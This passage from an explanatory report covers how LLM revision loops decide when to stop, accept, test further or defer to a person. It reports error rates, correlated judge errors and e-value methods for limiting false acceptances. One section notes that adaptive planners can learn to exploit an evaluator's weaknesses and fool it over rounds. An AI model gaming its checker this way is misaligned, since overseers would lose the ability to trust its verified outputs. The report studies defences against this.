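The cause was a bad estimate of the evaluator's error rates. VRR-Stop normally estimates these rates without labels, by splitting plans into a group that tends to win votes and a group that doesn't, but here the two groups looked almost the same. It estimated a false rejection rate of 7.7% when the true rate was 61%. With less data, its estimate had been closer, at 27%.

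A valid answer typically got about three of eight votes. With the true rates, three votes say almost nothing, and a prior of 80% stays at 80%. With the estimated rates, a valid answer should get seven or eight votes, so three votes push the probability below 1%. The loop then sent right answers to a reviser that damaged 94% of them. (Wu and colleagues write that the bad estimate inflated the probability of validity, but by their own formula it lowered it.)

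VRR-Guard is a proposed fallback for such cases. It keeps the first plan unless a later version gets at least five more votes than the first plan, out of eight. A first plan with four or more votes is therefore never replaced. With the Llama evaluator, 79.3% of the answers the fallback returned were valid. Keeping whichever version had the most votes, with no required margin, scored 45 points lower.

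| Model and task | No revision | Five revisions | VRR-Stop | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, ordinary prompt | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3B, altered problem | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 7B, altered problem | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, altered problem | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, altered problem | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
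| Qwen 7B, harder mathematics | 79.8% | 15.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen 7B, single tool calls | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

In the first row, where revision helped, the fallback's caution lowered its score by 3.5 points compared with VRR-Stop and 6.5 compared with five compulsory revisions. VRR-Stop beat no revision in only two of the seven settings. The researchers chose the five-vote margin by replaying these same runs, which may make the fallback look slightly better than it is.

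A team can tell which rule it needs by comparing the evaluator's approval rate on plans known to be right with its rate on plans known to be wrong. If the rates are close, calibrated stopping is unsafe. Wu and colleagues tested the two methods separately, so we don't know how well a loop would switch between them on its own.

A wider comparison also found that no rule was best in every case. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open models on three sets of questions, covering 82 combinations of model and question set. Each model could keep its first answer, always revise it, or follow a learned rule that decided whether to revise based on features of that answer, such as the model's confidence. For a Qwen2.5 model on reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the learned rule raised it to 86.0%. For a Qwen3 coding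 model on questions about causes, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the learned rule left it at 56.1% because it blocked the useful revisions. Zhang calls the learned-rule results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that training and test questions were separate in every case.

### Why repeated votes can mislead

VRR-Stop's formula treats each vote as independent evidence, which is wrong if the evaluator makes the same mistake every time. In the earlier example, four approvals gave a 99.8% probability that the plan was valid. But suppose the 20% false acceptance rate comes entirely from a blind spot, so the evaluator always approves the same fifth of wrong plans and always rejects the rest. Then 66% of valid plans and 20% of wrong ones would get four approvals, and the true probability would be only 77%.

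Eight approvals in a row would be even weaker evidence that a plan is valid, because valid plans sometimes lose a vote by chance and plans in the blind spot never do. The probability would be 68%, whereas the formula would put it above 99.99%.

Averaging scores has the same limit. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) explains that repeated evaluation reduces an evaluator's random variation but not its bias. In that study, accuracy rose only from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with sixteen.

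For a panel of *k* judges, a standard formula converts shared errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ for nine models from seven developers as they judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

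All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for labelling products for online shops, where 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes. Errors correlated more strongly within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving an existing judge a new prompt.

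Whether extra votes are worth collecting depends on the task. On one mathematics benchmark, Iyengar found that at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, and that nine votes were no better than one. On difficult science questions, nine votes raised success by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

Majority voting is a poor way to find an error that most of an evaluator's readings miss. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found it nearly useless for checking mathematical proofs. Rejecting a proof as soon as any reading reported an error worked better, because the models seldom reported errors in correct proofs. This rule would be very wasteful with an evaluator that often rejects valid plans.

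### Limiting the share of wrong acceptances

A team may care more about how often the loop returns a wrong plan than about when revision stops helping. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, October 2026) gives a method for limiting these errors. The method allows for a planner that learns from the evaluator's earlier scores and exploits its weaknesses.

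They limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong plans among those the loop accepts. A run that accepts nothing counts as zero. If each run stops at its first acceptance, a 10% limit means that at most 10% of all runs end with a wrong plan. The error rate among accepted plans can be higher than 10%. If only 20% of runs accepted a plan, half of those plans could be wrong without breaking the limit.

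The method needs complete past runs in which an expensive, trusted check has labelled every round's plan right or wrong. At each round, it measures the evidence for the new plan with an e-value, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when the plan is wrong. A wrong plan therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching an e-value of 20.

The e-value works like the payout of a bet. A bettor sees the evaluator's latest scores for the new plan shuffled among those of 99 wrong plans from the same round of past runs, without knowing which scores are the new plan's. The bettor spreads one dollar over the 100 sets of scores, staking more on those that look typical of right plans, and receives 100 times the stake on the new plan's set. If the new plan is wrong, its scores look like the others, so the average payout is at most a dollar. A stake of 30 cents on the new plan's set gives an e-value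 of 30.

The loop has many chances to make a mistake, so it has to divide its error allowance among the rounds. With a 10% limit split equally over 30 rounds, the first acceptance needs an e-value of 300, which is impossible with 99 past wrong plans because the e-value can't exceed 100. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second batch of labelled runs to find how far they can safely lower the required e-value. A tenfold reduction would bring it down to 30. If the past runs don't support any of the settings they try, the loop accepts nothing.

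The method works with an adaptive planner because it compares each round with the same round of past runs. If planners have usually learned to fool the evaluator by round 20, the wrong plans from round 20 of past runs will also have high scores, so a high score will count for less. In a simulation where the evaluator's scores gradually shifted towards wrong answers, the false discovery rate averaged 8.2%, within the 10% limit.

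The researchers also tested the method on protein design, where a program proposes a structure that has to hold a given fragment in place. A fast model, ESMFold, helped score the designs, and the best one guided the next round. A slower model, AlphaFold 3, provided the trusted label. The researchers ran each of two design programs 300 times, with 30 rounds per run. They held out each run in turn, using 199 of the others to compute e-values and 100 to set the threshold. Looser limits led to more designs and more errors, as expected. Letting the loop collect five or ten designs instead of one barely changed the error rate.

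This was a fairly easy test of whether past runs carry over to new work, because the 300 runs came from only ten design problems and each held-out run shared its problem with 29 labelled runs. The guarantee requires past and new runs to be comparable, which they may not be if the planner, evaluator or type of task changes. Labelling also takes a lot of computation, since 300 runs of 30 rounds needed 9,000 AlphaFold 3 checks for each program.

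A method can limit one kind of error without limiting the other. *E-valuator* (2025) uses related statistics to flag agent runs that are likely to fail, and it limits how often it flags runs that would have succeeded. This protects good runs from interruption but doesn't limit how many bad runs go unflagged.

### When to run a costlier test, ask a person or decline

The probability that a plan is valid can also determine what to do with it. Suppose executing a valid plan gains $100, executing an invalid one loses $1,000, and not acting gains and loses nothing. Suppose also that a $30 test always shows whether the plan is valid.

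| Probability that the plan is valid | Average result of acting at once | Average result of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | +$98 | +$70 |
| 92% | +$12 | +$62 |
| 77% | −$153 | +$47 |
| 24% | −$736 | −$6 |

The team should act at once in the first row, test first in the next two, and revise the plan or decline in the last. Shared errors are costly here because a team that takes four approvals to mean a 99.8% chance that the plan is right, when the true chance is 77%, will skip the test and lose $153 on average. In general, testing beats acting at once when the test costs less than the probability of error multiplied by the damage.

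In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) built such a sequence for judging factual answers. The judge first uses its own knowledge. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and judges again. If its confidence is still too low, it gives no verdict and flags the answer for a person. The researchers used labelled examples to set both confidence thresholds so that wrong verdicts, whether approvals or rejections, stayed below a chosen share of all verdicts given. The table shows how many answers a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge could handle without a person.

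| Limit on mistaken verdicts | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 21% | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 2% | 26% | 64% | 86% |

A strict error limit can leave nearly all the work to people. On one set of questions with a 20% limit, however, the web search raised the share that a smaller judge could handle from 7% to 82%. The search also left the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches on two of the question sets three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the old thresholds still kept errors within the limit.

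The more resource-intensive check must also be trustworthy. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that passing a simulator guarantees nothing about how a plan will perform in the physical world until someone has measured the simulator's errors against real outcomes.

Some doubts are about what the user wants, and no test of the plan can settle them. The same paper describes KnowNo, a robot planner that scores several possible next actions and keeps those above a threshold. Its designers use example instructions with known answers to set the threshold, so that the kept actions include the right one with a probability the user chooses. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help. Given a request for a tower of "red, blue and yellow", such a robot might keep both red and yellow as candidates for the bottom block. Either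 tower would pass a test in a simulator, so the robot has to ask the user which one to build.
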